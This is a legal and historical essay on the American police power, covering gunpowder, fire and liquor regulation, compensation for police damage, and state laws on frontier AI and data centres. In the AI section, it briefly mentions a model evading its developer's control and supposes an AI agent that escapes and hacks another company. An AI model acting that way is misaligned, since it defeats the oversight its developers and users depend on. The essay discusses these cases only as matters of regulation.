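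Other courts have reached similar results on narrower grounds. In August 2022 an armed fugitive threw Carlos Pena out of his print shop in Los Angeles and barricaded himself inside. After thirteen hours the police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof and windows, causing more than $60,000 of damage by Pena's account, but the fugitive had already escaped. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the city owed Pena nothing because the police had acted reasonably in the necessary defence of public safety. The court declined to decide whether every use of the police power is exempt from the duty to compensate.

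Courts and lawyers disagree about which courts accept a general exception. The Ninth Circuit counted the Federal Circuit, which hears many claims against the national government, among the courts that reject one. Hadley's lawyers counted it among those that accept one in their brief in *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2026).

The narrower rule comes from the old cases on pulling down houses to stop fires. In *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned how broadly those cases apply. Texas police had done about $50,000 of damage to Vicki Baker's house while trying to capture an armed kidnapper. Sotomayor pointed out that the fire cases involved property that was going to be destroyed anyway, whereas the damage to Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable". She added that the city would certainly have had to pay if it had razed the house for a park.

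Sotomayor's distinction seems right. From Shaw to Freund, the usual reason for not paying owners under the police power is that nobody has a right to use property harmfully. But Pena was using his shop for printing, and the danger came from an armed stranger. The Ninth Circuit relied on Vattel's warning about the cost of paying for war damage, but Vattel made an exception for damage done deliberately as a precaution, and the police aimed the canisters at the shop on purpose.

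A general exception would also be hard to reconcile with *Mahon* and *Lucas*. Pennsylvania and South Carolina were both using the police power when they restricted mining and building, and the Supreme Court still treated the restrictions as takings. The Sixth Circuit made this point when it rejected a general exception in 2024, although it denied the owners compensation, reasoning that police have always had a right to use reasonable force to make an arrest.

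On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Hadley, Pena and Chicago car cases, as Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reported. Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, wrote that few of the lower courts had explained where a police-power exception comes from. She also urged them to ensure that deference to the police power "does not eclipse constitutional rights", according to Reason's *Gorsuch and Sotomayor unite in another civil liberties case* (2026). The question of a police-power exception therefore remains open nationally.

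Many owners go unpaid. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (Warren, Tiezzi and Menjou, 2026) found more than 2,700 claims for police damage in 222 local jurisdictions between 2015 and 2023. Governments denied 60 per cent of the claims with known outcomes, and more than 90 per cent of claimants had not been the target of the police action. The median claim was $1,260, which suggests that paying would often be cheap. The study comes from the Institute for Justice, which represented Pena. State law can also help owners when federal law does not. The Texas constitution provides for compensation when the government takes, damages or destroys property. In May 2026 a federal appeals court let Baker use that remedy after her federal claim had failed, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive.

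### What a valid safety restriction had to show

No single court applied all these limits at once. Taken together, they required a government to show that:

1. The body that made the rule had authority to make it under a constitution, statute or charter.
2. The rule protected the public generally and was not a favour to one group.
3. It had a real connection to the danger, although officials could choose between competing expert opinions.
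4. Its burden on owners was not out of proportion to its purpose.
5. It treated people who posed the same danger alike, both on paper and in practice.
6. Owners could challenge the facts in court, at least afterwards, if officials destroyed particular property as a nuisance.
7. The government would pay if the rule amounted to a taking, which since 1922 has included a regulation that goes too far.

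## How far the historical record supports Novak

The judges who lifted Hudson's injunction in 1838 and reversed a tavern keeper's conviction in 1856 did not treat the public's rights as absolute. William Novak nevertheless wrote of this period that "private rights were relative; public rights were absolute", a line that Scheiber quotes in order to dispute it. Novak's account makes four claims, and each could be right or wrong without the others:

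1. Regulation reached nearly every part of economic and social life.
2. Courts treated the rights of the public as superior to private rights.
3. Officials enforced the rules.
4. After about 1877, a different legal order replaced this one, with a more centralised state and stronger constitutional rights for individuals.

Scheiber had argued for thirty years that American law had a strong tradition of public rights, and he thought Novak had added a great deal of evidence for it. But he objected to the claim that this tradition dominated everything else.

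### How much governments regulated

The statute books support the first claim. In an essay on "overruling necessity", published in Gerstle and Isaac's *States of Exception in American History* (2020), Novak lists subjects that New York's legislature regulated between 1781 and 1801, including lotteries, usury, pedlars, cursing, drunkenness, setting fire to woods, ship quarantine, the practice of medicine, beggars and dogs. Scheiber quotes a similar list from a 1986 encyclopedia article by William Letwin. State and local governments set what bakers, ferries and chimney sweeps could charge, licensed auctioneers and taverns, and inspected onions, butter, nails and shingles. Scheiber was arguing that historians already knew this, although Novak had complained of their "terminal neglect".

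A list of laws does not show how many people they affected. Nearly eight in ten American workers were in agriculture in 1820, and 63 per cent still were in 1840. Almost all of Novak's examples on fire and public health come from towns. Scheiber had spent years studying the records of the canal projects, in which farmers and millers almost never mentioned any regulation of their daily work. He therefore rejected Novak's statement that licensing "left little in the early American economy untouched".

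This objection is largely right about free farmers, although inspectors checked some farm produce on its way to market. But the figures for farm workers also include enslaved people, whose lives the law controlled more closely than anyone else's, and not for their own welfare.

### Whether public rights came first

Earlier historians had given two other accounts of what American judges valued most. Edward Corwin, who began publishing on the subject in 1911, thought they mainly protected vested rights, meaning established property rights that legislatures could not take away. Willard Hurst, who studied the Wisconsin lumber industry of the 1830s to the 1870s, thought that "productivity was the central test". In his account, courts often preferred people putting property to active use over owners who wanted to be left undisturbed, and he called this use of law "the release of energy". Hurst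 thought growth was compatible with active government, since Wisconsin firmly controlled the rivers that the lumber companies used.

Scheiber found all three principles in the cases and denied that any of them dominated. In *Callender v. Marsh* (1823), the court denied compensation to the owner of a house whose foundations Boston had exposed by regrading a street, because anyone who buys a lot on a hill should expect such changes. In *People v. Platt* (1819), the court ruled for the owners of dams that blocked salmon on the Saranac River. It struck down New York laws for removing the dams without compensation, because the river had never been navigable and counted as private.

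Scheiber also pointed to private lawsuits. In 1842, nine years before *Alger*, Shaw's court held that a railroad did not have to compensate a worker for an injury that a fellow employee had caused, reasoning that the worker had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job when he took it. Shaw left railroad workers to bargain for their own safety, even though he thought a legislature could protect villagers from a powder magazine.

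Novak and Scheiber are partly answering different questions. Novak is mostly right about who usually won when an owner challenged a safety law. The railroad case does not count against him, because the worker was not relying on a safety statute. Scheiber is right about which principle explains American law as a whole, because the same judges built the law of contract and workplace accidents around individual choice. "Absolute" is too strong on either question. Novak wrote elsewhere in the book that public law contained "a diverse set of legal and social priorities", which Scheiber noticed was much closer to his own view.

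Novak maintained his position in a 2020 essay, which describes public right under *salus populi* as "always supreme, trumping private right". Some of his evidence comes from the Confederation Congress, which debated in September 1787 whether to send the proposed Constitution to state conventions. Under the Articles of Confederation, every state legislature had to confirm any change, but the new Constitution needed only nine states. Henry Lee argued that Congress could act on "the great principle of necessity or the salus populi". Richard Henry Lee replied that the doctrine was dangerous and that all tyrants had used it. Congress then sent the Constitution to the states. The debate shows that American politicians knew the maxim well and that some would let it override written law. But because they disagreed about the maxim, the debate is poor evidence that public right was always supreme.

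The essay also traces the whole police power to necessity. Novak cites treatise writers such as W. P. Prentice, who in 1894 described police powers as arising under "the law of overruling necessity". Lawyers clearly did talk this way, but the emergency cases cannot explain New York's rules on pedlars and dogs or justify a building code.

### Whether anyone enforced the rules

The legal historian Lawrence Friedman thought many of the rules on markets and the inspection of goods "probably never lived except on paper", at least in the western states. Scheiber took this seriously because American governments were poor. The public resisted taxes above two to four per cent of national income, and Scheiber asked why people so committed to the community would not pay for it.

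He also knew how badly some officials had performed. The office that managed Ohio's canal lands was understaffed and corrupt, and buyers widely evaded the law. Railroad companies fought off most regulation for fifty years. When Ohio built a reservoir in Mercer County in 1844, residents feared that the flooded timber would make them ill. The legislature ordered the canal administrators to remove the trees, but they ignored the order. A crowd then broke the banks and drained the reservoir, and a grand jury cleared the people responsible.

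These examples are less useful for judging safety rules in towns. Railroads and land sales involved large sums and powerful interests, while a shopkeeper who kept too much gunpowder had frightened neighbours to deal with. Enforcement could also be cheap. New York let informers keep part of the fines and charged merchants for using the powder magazine, so it did not need high taxes to run the system. Cheap enforcement could still be poor, as it was when steamboat inspectors lived on five-dollar fees. But some officials had real power. In 1865 New York's shipowners complained that the local health officer had "more power than the President of the United States", though they wanted less regulation and may have exaggerated.

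Novak had expected the objection about enforcement. In a note to his 1996 book, the year before Scheiber's review, he gave four replies:

- Every case he had read concerned a rule that somebody "distinctly enforced", and these cases were only "the tip of the iceberg".
- An untypical case can still reveal what a society believes. His example was *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy.
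- Nobody expects any law to be completely effective.
- The surviving records are too poor to prove the case for or against enforcement.

Scheiber accepted that no law works perfectly, but he wanted to know roughly how well these laws had worked. He also agreed about the limits of the records, which weaken Novak's argument as much as his critics'. If nobody can tell how often officials enforced the rules, Novak can neither dismiss lax enforcement as a "myth" nor claim that there was "intense regulation and public monitoring".

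His argument about the iceberg is better, but it depends on what an appeal can show. An appellate case proves that a rule existed, that somebody tried to enforce it at least once, and that one side thought the result worth fighting over. It does not show how many other people broke the rule. In a town with a hundred gunpowder shops, the fire wardens might catch five merchants keeping too much powder, and one of the five might appeal. The law reports would look the same whether those five were the only offenders or all hundred merchants were breaking the rule.

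Appeals also tend to come from unusual disputes. A merchant with forty pounds of powder and no defense had little reason to appeal, while Foote could at least argue that his powder was only passing through. A small number of appeals is therefore consistent with either routine enforcement or no enforcement.

New York's efforts to control pigs show that a conviction can give a misleading impression of firm enforcement. According to the Gotham Center's *The Pigs of The City of New York*, the city set a penalty in 1744 of three shillings a day for each hog kept south of the Fresh Water, but pigs remained a problem. The legal scholar Fisher describes an early nineteenth-century case in which a New York court convicted a butcher of public nuisance for keeping pigs in the city. The conviction also shows that someone was still keeping pigs there more than half a century after the 1744 law.

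Upriver, the village of Troy banned loose pigs in 1798 and restricted them again in 1838, after it had become a city. The Hart Cluett Museum's *Troy Pigs Out* quotes an 1877 complaint in the local newspaper that pigs still roamed the streets "at pleasure". Hendrik Hartog, who made the butcher's case famous among legal historians, wrote that law was "an arena of conflict" between different visions of society, a line Kreitner quotes in *Pigs and Positivism*. A rule could remain law for decades while people on the street continued to dispute it.

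Better evidence would come from comparing trial-court records, ledgers of fines and lists of licence holders with the number of businesses that the rules covered. *Yick Wo* is a rare case in which the record included such figures, with totals for the city's laundries and permits. Novak conceded that a convincing answer would need "a deeper investigation of prosecution, litigation, and local governance". Until somebody does that work for gunpowder or fire limits, we can say only that enforcement is more plausible there than elsewhere, because people fear explosions more than nuisances such as pigs, and firemen had their own lives to protect.

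Scheiber's remark that fires and similar catastrophes drew the most extreme responses supports this. He meant it as a limit on Novak's thesis, since a government that blows up houses to stop a fire from spreading may still be lax about inspecting butter. But it also means Novak's strongest critic accepted his account most readily where public safety was at stake.

### Whether the old order ended in 1877

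Novak thought regulation continued after 1877, though his claim about dates is easy to misread as saying it stopped then. In his account, a local system based on common law and custom gave way to a national one, in which a stronger state and stronger individual rights developed together. He saw an early sign of this change in *Wynehamer*, where New York's judges put private property above the old tradition of public rights.

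His 2020 essay focuses on the growth of the state. In *United States v. Dewitt* (1870), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no general police power. Congress then got around this limit by using its powers over commerce, taxation and the mails, passing the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act in 1914. Novak's *Legal Origins of the Modern American State* likewise plays down "occasional tabloid constitutional cases" such as *Lochner* and gives more weight to the mass of everyday law-making.

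Law-making clearly became more national, but the change in legal ideas looks less sudden than Novak suggests. He associates the language of sovereignty with the later period, but in 1847 Taney had already defined the police power in terms of sovereignty. Scheiber reads *Alger* as combining sovereignty with the common law of nuisance. *Wynehamer* came two decades before the supposed break and was almost unique among state decisions of its time.

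The later period was not uniformly hostile to regulation either. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory vaccination in the same year it decided *Lochner*. Letwin called the *Lochner* era "a relatively short interval" in which federal judges struck down a few kinds of economic regulation. Scheiber thought it was too early to judge Novak's account of these years, because Novak had not yet published his planned second book. *The Power to Govern Men and Things*, a chapter of Daniel Rodriguez's *Good Governing* (2024), calls for "a more nuanced appraisal" of the half-century after Reconstruction, when legislators and administrators, as well as courts, reshaped the police power.

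The year 1877 therefore works best as a rough marker of a slow change. It is least useful for safety law. In 1880, New York's highest court relied on the old law of nuisance to make it easier for neighbours to recover damages after a gunpowder explosion.

### What is established and what is contested

In *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, Rodriguez calls his view of an ambitious police power broadly congruent with the work of both Novak and Scheiber. He agrees with both because he accepts that state governments had wide powers from the beginning but thinks those powers were always in tension with private rights. In *Power for the People*, Rodriguez (2024) adds that wide regulation was "only part of the context". The framers of the first state constitutions had just escaped an overbearing government and wanted to protect property and liberty from another.

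Novak stresses the common law as the source of the police power, while Rodriguez traces it to the state constitutions. A power that comes from a constitution is subject to that constitution's limits from the start. The Federalist Society's *The Police Power, Good Governing, and Big Tech* goes further and says that people have "mostly forgotten" the original limits. The power did have limits, but a legislature that regulated cursing and lotteries in the 1780s and 1790s did not consider them very strict.

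Some of Novak's thesis is now well established. American governments regulated widely from the beginning, and courts usually upheld their rules against fire, explosions and disease. These facts are enough to refute the popular belief in a golden age of laissez-faire. A merchant who built a powder magazine in 1850 could not reasonably have expected it to go unregulated.

Historians still dispute whether public rights outranked every other principle, how sharply the law changed after 1877, and how often anyone enforced the rules. The dispute over enforcement matters most to people who cite these laws as a success. Novak's thousand cases are strong evidence that legislatures had the authority to restrict dangerous property, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions kept people safe.

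## Whether a liberal society can accept the maxim

Novak's history makes it harder to cite the old gunpowder and building laws as precedents. In his account, those laws came from a society that put the public's rights first. If he is right, a reader who starts from individual rights can answer that the laws rest on a premise few liberals share, and will find the precedents less persuasive.

A liberal can still accept a law while rejecting its makers' stated reasons, as long as liberal principles support it too. Two cases show how far liberal principles support laws made for other reasons. In the first, a merchant, much like the defendants in *Sands*, wants to keep fifty barrels of gunpowder in a sound brick building beside a row of houses, and nothing has exploded. In the second, a state bans the sale of liquor for drinking, as Maine did in 1851.

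### Locke's limited government

Locke invoked the maxim in the *Second Treatise of Government* while discussing decayed towns that still sent members to Parliament. He thought a ruler who gave the people fairer representation was following it, but he was not describing a general power to do whatever seemed beneficial.

Locke defined political power as a right to make laws for "the regulating and preserving of property", and "only for the public good". By property he often meant people's lives and liberties as well as their possessions. He wrote that people form governments mainly to enjoy their property in peace and safety. The public good therefore both empowers and limits the legislature, which may not deliberately impoverish its subjects or take their property without their consent or that of their representatives.

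On this view the legislature can limit the powder store by ordinary legislation, because an explosion would kill the neighbours and destroy their houses. Locke kept a separate power, called prerogative, for accidents the law had not foreseen. His example in the *Second Treatise of Government* was pulling down "an innocent man's house" to stop a fire when the next house is burning. A ruler could do this without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, if it served the public good.

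Locke's answer on liquor is less clear. In his letter on religious toleration, he wrote that laws protect people's goods and health from the fraud and violence of others, but not from their own neglect. That counts against a ban meant to save drinkers from themselves. A legislature could still defend a ban as preserving other people's lives from drunken violence, and Locke gave no rule for when that reason is good enough.

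### Mill on poisons and drink

John Stuart Mill tried to supply such a rule in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may not punish conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, but may hold people accountable for harming others. He counted "damage, or probability of damage" as a possible reason to interfere, so the state need not wait for an injury. But he did not think damage always justified interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, yet they have no right to complain.

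Mill called trade "a social act" because selling goods to the public affects other people. He supported free trade mainly because it produced cheaper and better goods. He therefore had no objection in principle to rules on sanitation or on the safety of workers in dangerous jobs. He treated the Maine Law differently because it aimed to stop people from buying alcohol, which infringed the buyer's liberty.

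Mill discussed poisons, though not gunpowder stores. If people used poison only for murder, he wrote, the state could rightly ban its manufacture and sale. Since poison also has honest uses, he looked for rules that would hinder a murderer without much hindering anyone else. He thought the state could require a warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know that a drug is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would be too expensive and some buyers could not get one.

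He preferred a register, an idea he took from Jeremy Bentham. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. This procedure would delay an honest buyer by a few minutes and provide evidence against a poisoner.

Mill also considered a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may seize the person, who presumably does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn the person and let them decide. The powder merchant's neighbours, however, bear much of the risk and have not chosen it, so Mill's principles allow the state to limit his store of powder.

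Mill worried more about prevention than about punishment because officials can abuse preventive powers more easily. He wrote that almost any freedom could be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier to commit. A harm principle can therefore justify a wide range of restrictions if officials do not have to show that the danger is serious.

Mill rejected a ban on liquor because people who use it legitimately need sellers. But he thought some control was justified because sellers profit from drunkenness. The state could license only respectable people, set closing hours, and withdraw a licence after repeated disorder. It could also penalise someone convicted of drunken violence for getting drunk again.

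Mill opposed reducing the number of public houses to keep temptation away from workers, because he thought this treated them as children. He also opposed taxing drink just to discourage it. But since the state had to tax something, he approved of taxing drink up to the point that raised the most revenue, even if the tax was heavy.

### A power only to prevent wrongs

Natural-rights and libertarian writers believe that people have property rights before any government grants them, and that governments exist to protect those rights. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that Locke was not thinking of zoning or rent control when he wrote of "regulating" property. Locke probably meant, in part, making transactions regular, as the law does when it requires a written contract for land or keeps a public record of who owns it. Epstein cites Randy Barnett and Eric Claeys, two legal scholars with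 similar views. Claeys's later *Property in Common Law and Public Law* (2025) extends his work on natural property rights.

*The Proper Scope of the Police Power* (Barnett, 2004) proposes that states may "prohibit wrongful" conduct and "regulate rightful conduct". On the most natural reading, a state may ban an activity that violates other people's rights, but may only control how people carry on one that does not.

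A rights theorist has to decide whether a merchant who stores gunpowder wrongs his neighbours before it explodes. If creating a risk never violates a right, they can sue only after an explosion, when they may be dead and he may be unable to pay. But if every risk did, nobody would be allowed to light a stove. The theorist therefore needs a threshold that depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Fifty barrels beside a row of houses would cross most reasonable thresholds, and even Tiedeman accepted a rule on how far gunpowder had to be from houses.

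Barnett's formula also helps with the hardest part of Shaw's argument in *Alger*, which is punishing a merchant whose magazine is closer than the statute allows but endangers nobody. Storing powder there may be rightful, but the state can still regulate where merchants do it. To ban magazines everywhere, the state would have to show that storing powder is wrongful everywhere.

Selling liquor to a willing adult violates nobody's rights, so on this view a state may regulate the sale but not ban it. Mill reached a similar result, although he was protecting the buyer's liberty and did not think the seller had a comparable right.

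Some libertarians also claim that theirs was the original American view. *The Evolving Police Power* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000) summarises the conventional story that *sic utere* limited early regulation until *salus populi* replaced it around 1900. But judges used both justifications long before then, so the libertarian reading is stronger as an argument about what the police power should be than as an account of what early judges thought it was.

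### The wider power as self-government

Novak and Rodriguez defend a government power to promote the common good as well as to stop people from wronging each other. In *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, Rodriguez argues that the framers of the early state constitutions wanted energetic governments that would reduce dangers and help citizens prosper. He thinks government is obliged to do this as well as permitted to.

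Much of what Rodriguez wants is compatible with a harm principle. In *Spheres of Regulatory Governance*, another chapter of *Good Governing*, he argues for a modern version of *sic utere* that covers future and even speculative harms, including those from new technologies, as well as harms that nobody can trace to one person. Someone who catches Covid in a crowded town usually cannot prove who passed it on, so a lawsuit would fail, but the state can require every business to take precautions. Rodriguez also warns that a duty to regulate every plausible risk could block innovation and impose costs out of proportion to the benefit.

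Law & Liberty's *The Forgotten Power of States* replies more directly to the charge that the old order was illiberal. It argues that nineteenth-century Americans considered making laws together through elected representatives to be part of liberty. The Declaration of Independence's first complaint against the king is that he refused to approve laws "necessary for the public good". The essay compares such laws to a contract, which restricts the people who sign it but is also an exercise of their freedom.

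The comparison is imperfect because a party to a contract can refuse to sign, while a voter on the losing side has to obey the law. The essay's answer is that early Americans valued individual liberty too. That is a fair historical point, but it doesn't settle what a majority may impose on someone who objects.

On the wider reading, a legislature can limit the powder store without deciding whether the merchant has wronged anyone. It can also ban liquor if it concludes that drinking does the community more harm than good, as long as the ban is constitutional. In *Mugler*, Harlan left that judgment mostly to Kansas. Mill and the libertarians would reject that reasoning because it counts a drinker's own bad habits as a reason for coercion.

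### Government as a household

The main weakness of the wider power is that it has no obvious limit. In 2021 New York City capped the commissions that delivery apps charged restaurants. A commentary published by the Federalist Society complains that the council made little effort to justify the cap on health or safety grounds, and simply moved money from one group of businesses to another. The council's supporters could reply that a city is better off when its restaurants survive. That reply is hard to reject under a pure welfare test.

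Law & Liberty suggests a limit, describing a reasonable regulation as one whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But the winners do not have to pay, so a law could meet this standard and still ruin a few people to provide small benefits to many. The essay adds that the means must fit the purpose, which would rule out a racially discriminatory regulation.

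In *The Police Power*, Markus Dubber thinks the power lacks limits because it came from the almost unlimited authority of a householder. In ancient Athens and Rome, the head of a household ruled his wife, servants and slaves, and managed both them and his goods for the household's welfare. Kings later claimed the same position over their kingdoms, and Blackstone called the king the "pater-familias of the nation". Legarre also explains the early doctrine of police by comparing the king to a father.

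Dubber, in *Criminal Police in the Rechtsstaat*, contrasts this kind of rule with law, under which free people govern themselves. A householder can manage well or badly, but the people he manages have no principle they can hold him to. If the police power works the same way, a citizen can complain that a regulation is inefficient but not that it is illegitimate.

*To Improve the State and Condition of Man* (Tomlins 2005), a review of Dubber's book, explains that Dubber associates law with remedies for harm and police with prevention. By that division, every limit on gunpowder counts as police, including limits that Mill and the libertarians could accept. Tomlins doubts that the two were ever so neatly separated. A published limit of 28 pounds that applies to everyone, including legislators, is not much like a father's discretion, while the San Francisco supervisors' power to refuse a laundry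 permit for any reason was much closer to it. Dubber's criticism is strongest against official discretion and against rules for people who have no say in making them.

Enslaved people had no say, and many of them literally lived under a householder's authority. Cosmonaut's *Garrisoning White Power* (2026), a review that quotes the historian Rao, describes how Virginia's General Court treated runaways as a public problem because they "disrupted public order". Enslavers expected other white people to watch for suspected runaways and arrest them. Tomlins points out that only 143 words separate the US Constitution's promise of liberty and general welfare from the clause that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one. Dubber and Valverde note in *Policing the Rechtsstaat* that states also used the police power to justify making interracial marriage a crime. In each case, the law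 left the people it controlled out of the public whose welfare counted.

Rodriguez replies that Americans knew the household model and rejected it. Their state constitutions, he writes, gave governments "bold, broad power tethered to constitutional guardrails". He adds that an unlimited power would have frightened citizens whose consent the new governments needed. He also quotes the encyclopedia article *State Police Power*, which calls Blackstone's definition a bad guide to American practice. But *State Police Power* also says that the Supreme Court did little better at explaining the power's limits. In 1824 Marshall came close to saying that the states' police power was whatever power the states had kept.

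The reply refutes the claim that the police power is inherently unlimited, since courts did strike down some laws that exceeded it. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about people whom the constitutions failed to protect. Rodriguez accepts that white men made nearly all the choices in the country's first century and long afterwards. He quotes Novak's statement that early states and localities were in "the constant habit" of passing discriminatory police laws. The Supreme Court did not strike down bans on interracial marriage until 1967.

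A narrower definition of the power would not have saved these people either. Slaveholders regarded human beings as property, so a government that only protected property could still have hunted runaways. The narrower definition does have a practical advantage over one based on general welfare, which lets an official justify using the power by pointing to any benefit at all. Under the narrower definition, the official must identify who else the activity would harm and explain how, which gives a judge a specific claim to test.

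### What all four positions accept

Locke, Mill, the natural-rights writers and the defenders of a wider power can all support a limit on the powder store, because it puts lives at serious risk, the neighbours have not agreed to that risk, and damages paid after an explosion could not help the people it killed. None of these reasons requires the public's rights to be supreme. A liberal can therefore accept the gunpowder limits even if Novak is entirely right about the people who wrote them.

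This agreement does not cover every restriction a frightened legislature might want. The danger has to be serious, and people who start from individual rights will expect the state to let the trade continue if there is a safe way to do so, as New York did with its public magazine. Fire limits are acceptable on similar grounds, because the owner can still build in brick.

Steamboats are a slightly harder case, because passengers choose to board. Mill's argument about the bridge might suggest warning them and letting them decide. But a boiler explosion could also kill the crew, and Mill allowed the state to make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. Passengers could not inspect a boiler themselves, so a warning would help only if someone competent had tested the boiler first.

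Other restrictions need the wider reading. A general ban on liquor is the clearest example, and Scotland's burial-linen rule is another. Louisiana could justify moving its slaughterhouses on the narrower ground of preventing harm, but it needed a broader argument for the monopoly. Pulling down a sound house to stop a fire also goes beyond preventing wrongs. Locke openly accepted this, while a libertarian would find it easier to accept if the city paid the owner.

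Poisons fall between these groups. A powder store can kill the neighbours by accident, but a bottle of poison in a shop usually endangers other people only if a buyer decides to misuse it. Mill would make the seller keep records, and Barnett's formula would let the state regulate the sale. Neither approach supports a complete ban on a poison that people mostly use for legitimate purposes. On the wider reading, a legislature could ban the poison if it thought the murders outweighed the legitimate uses.

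## What governments may do to AI developers today

American states have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, under the police power. So far, the main safety laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. The rules that stop companies from building apply to the data centres that house the computers, and officials defend these rules mostly by citing local effects such as demand for electricity and water.

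### State safety laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The California and New York laws share their thresholds but differ in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California | New York |
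|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Every developer of a covered model must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. New York also requires large developers to register with a new state office. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

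The computing threshold works much like Shaw's line in Boston harbour. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross it, and cannot escape the law by showing that the finished model is harmless. The revenue threshold is harder to defend on safety grounds, because two companies with equally capable models can have different duties. But a court applying the ordinary test for economic regulation would probably accept the cost to small companies as a good enough reason for exempting them.

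New York's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

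Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escapes and hacks another company without hurting anyone, the incident does not meet that part of the definition. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 was stricter and required factory owners to report every explosion, even a harmless one. New York also exempts the incident reports from its public records law, whereas the British government had to publish the results of its formal investigations.

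Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a promise to withhold a dangerous model has some legal force. But the developer writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

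At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not commit to automatically blocking the release of a model that had not passed independent safety tests, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but it does not rule out requiring a licence. Parliament faced a similar problem with new explosives in 1875 and let officials approve the plans for each factory.

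### Data centres

In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on large new data centres. The order stops permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul said the state would use the time to write rules that protect electricity customers, the environment, the power grid and local communities. In early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban 2026).

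Local governments had started earlier. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. In one week in September, eight jurisdictions approved new moratoria and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). Voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local votes in 2026 counted in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

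Edmond, Oklahoma, will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres until 30 June 2027, so that officials can study land use and possible regulations. A draft law in Memphis cites data centres' heavy demand for electricity and water, and their need for backup generators, substations and battery storage. Some governments have acted before any developer proposed a project (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

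These are ordinary uses of the police power, closer to fire limits than to the new AI safety laws. A city decides in advance where people may put up a kind of building that burdens its neighbours. Owners can still claim compensation if a restriction goes too far, but the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Hochul's pause has a separate weakness. She imposed it by executive order, so it is valid only if existing law gave her enough authority over permits.

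These local restrictions on data centres do not limit how capable or dangerous an AI model may be. Officials could give the same reasons for restricting a data centre that only stored photographs, and a company that cannot build in Edmond can train the same model elsewhere. To stop dangerous training, a government would need a rule aimed at the training itself.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana has legislated in the opposite direction. Under its Right to Compute Act of 2025, government may restrict people's ability to privately own or use computing resources "for lawful purposes" only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025). This is strict scrutiny, which courts normally reserve for laws that burden fundamental rights or classify people by race.

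Suppose a Montana county required a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Under the ordinary test for economic regulation, the county would win if a reasonable official could have believed that the licence would reduce the risk of a disaster. Under the stricter test in the Right to Compute Act, preventing mass deaths would clearly count as a compelling interest, but the county would also have to show that the licence was necessary and explain why a milder rule, such as an outside audit, would not be enough.

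The standard of review matters most when experts disagree. In *Jacobson*, Harlan let the legislature choose between two medical theories. A Montana judge applying strict scrutiny could not simply defer to the county's choice of experts, so uncertainty about the danger would favour the developer.

The act still allows some rules. Its definition of a compelling interest includes preventing or abating common-law nuisances caused by data centres, so it does not shield a data centre whose noise is a nuisance to its neighbours. The phrase "for lawful purposes" could allow many more rules. If a city made it illegal to train a certain kind of model, it could argue that anyone training one no longer had a lawful purpose. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt any ban from the act's limits.

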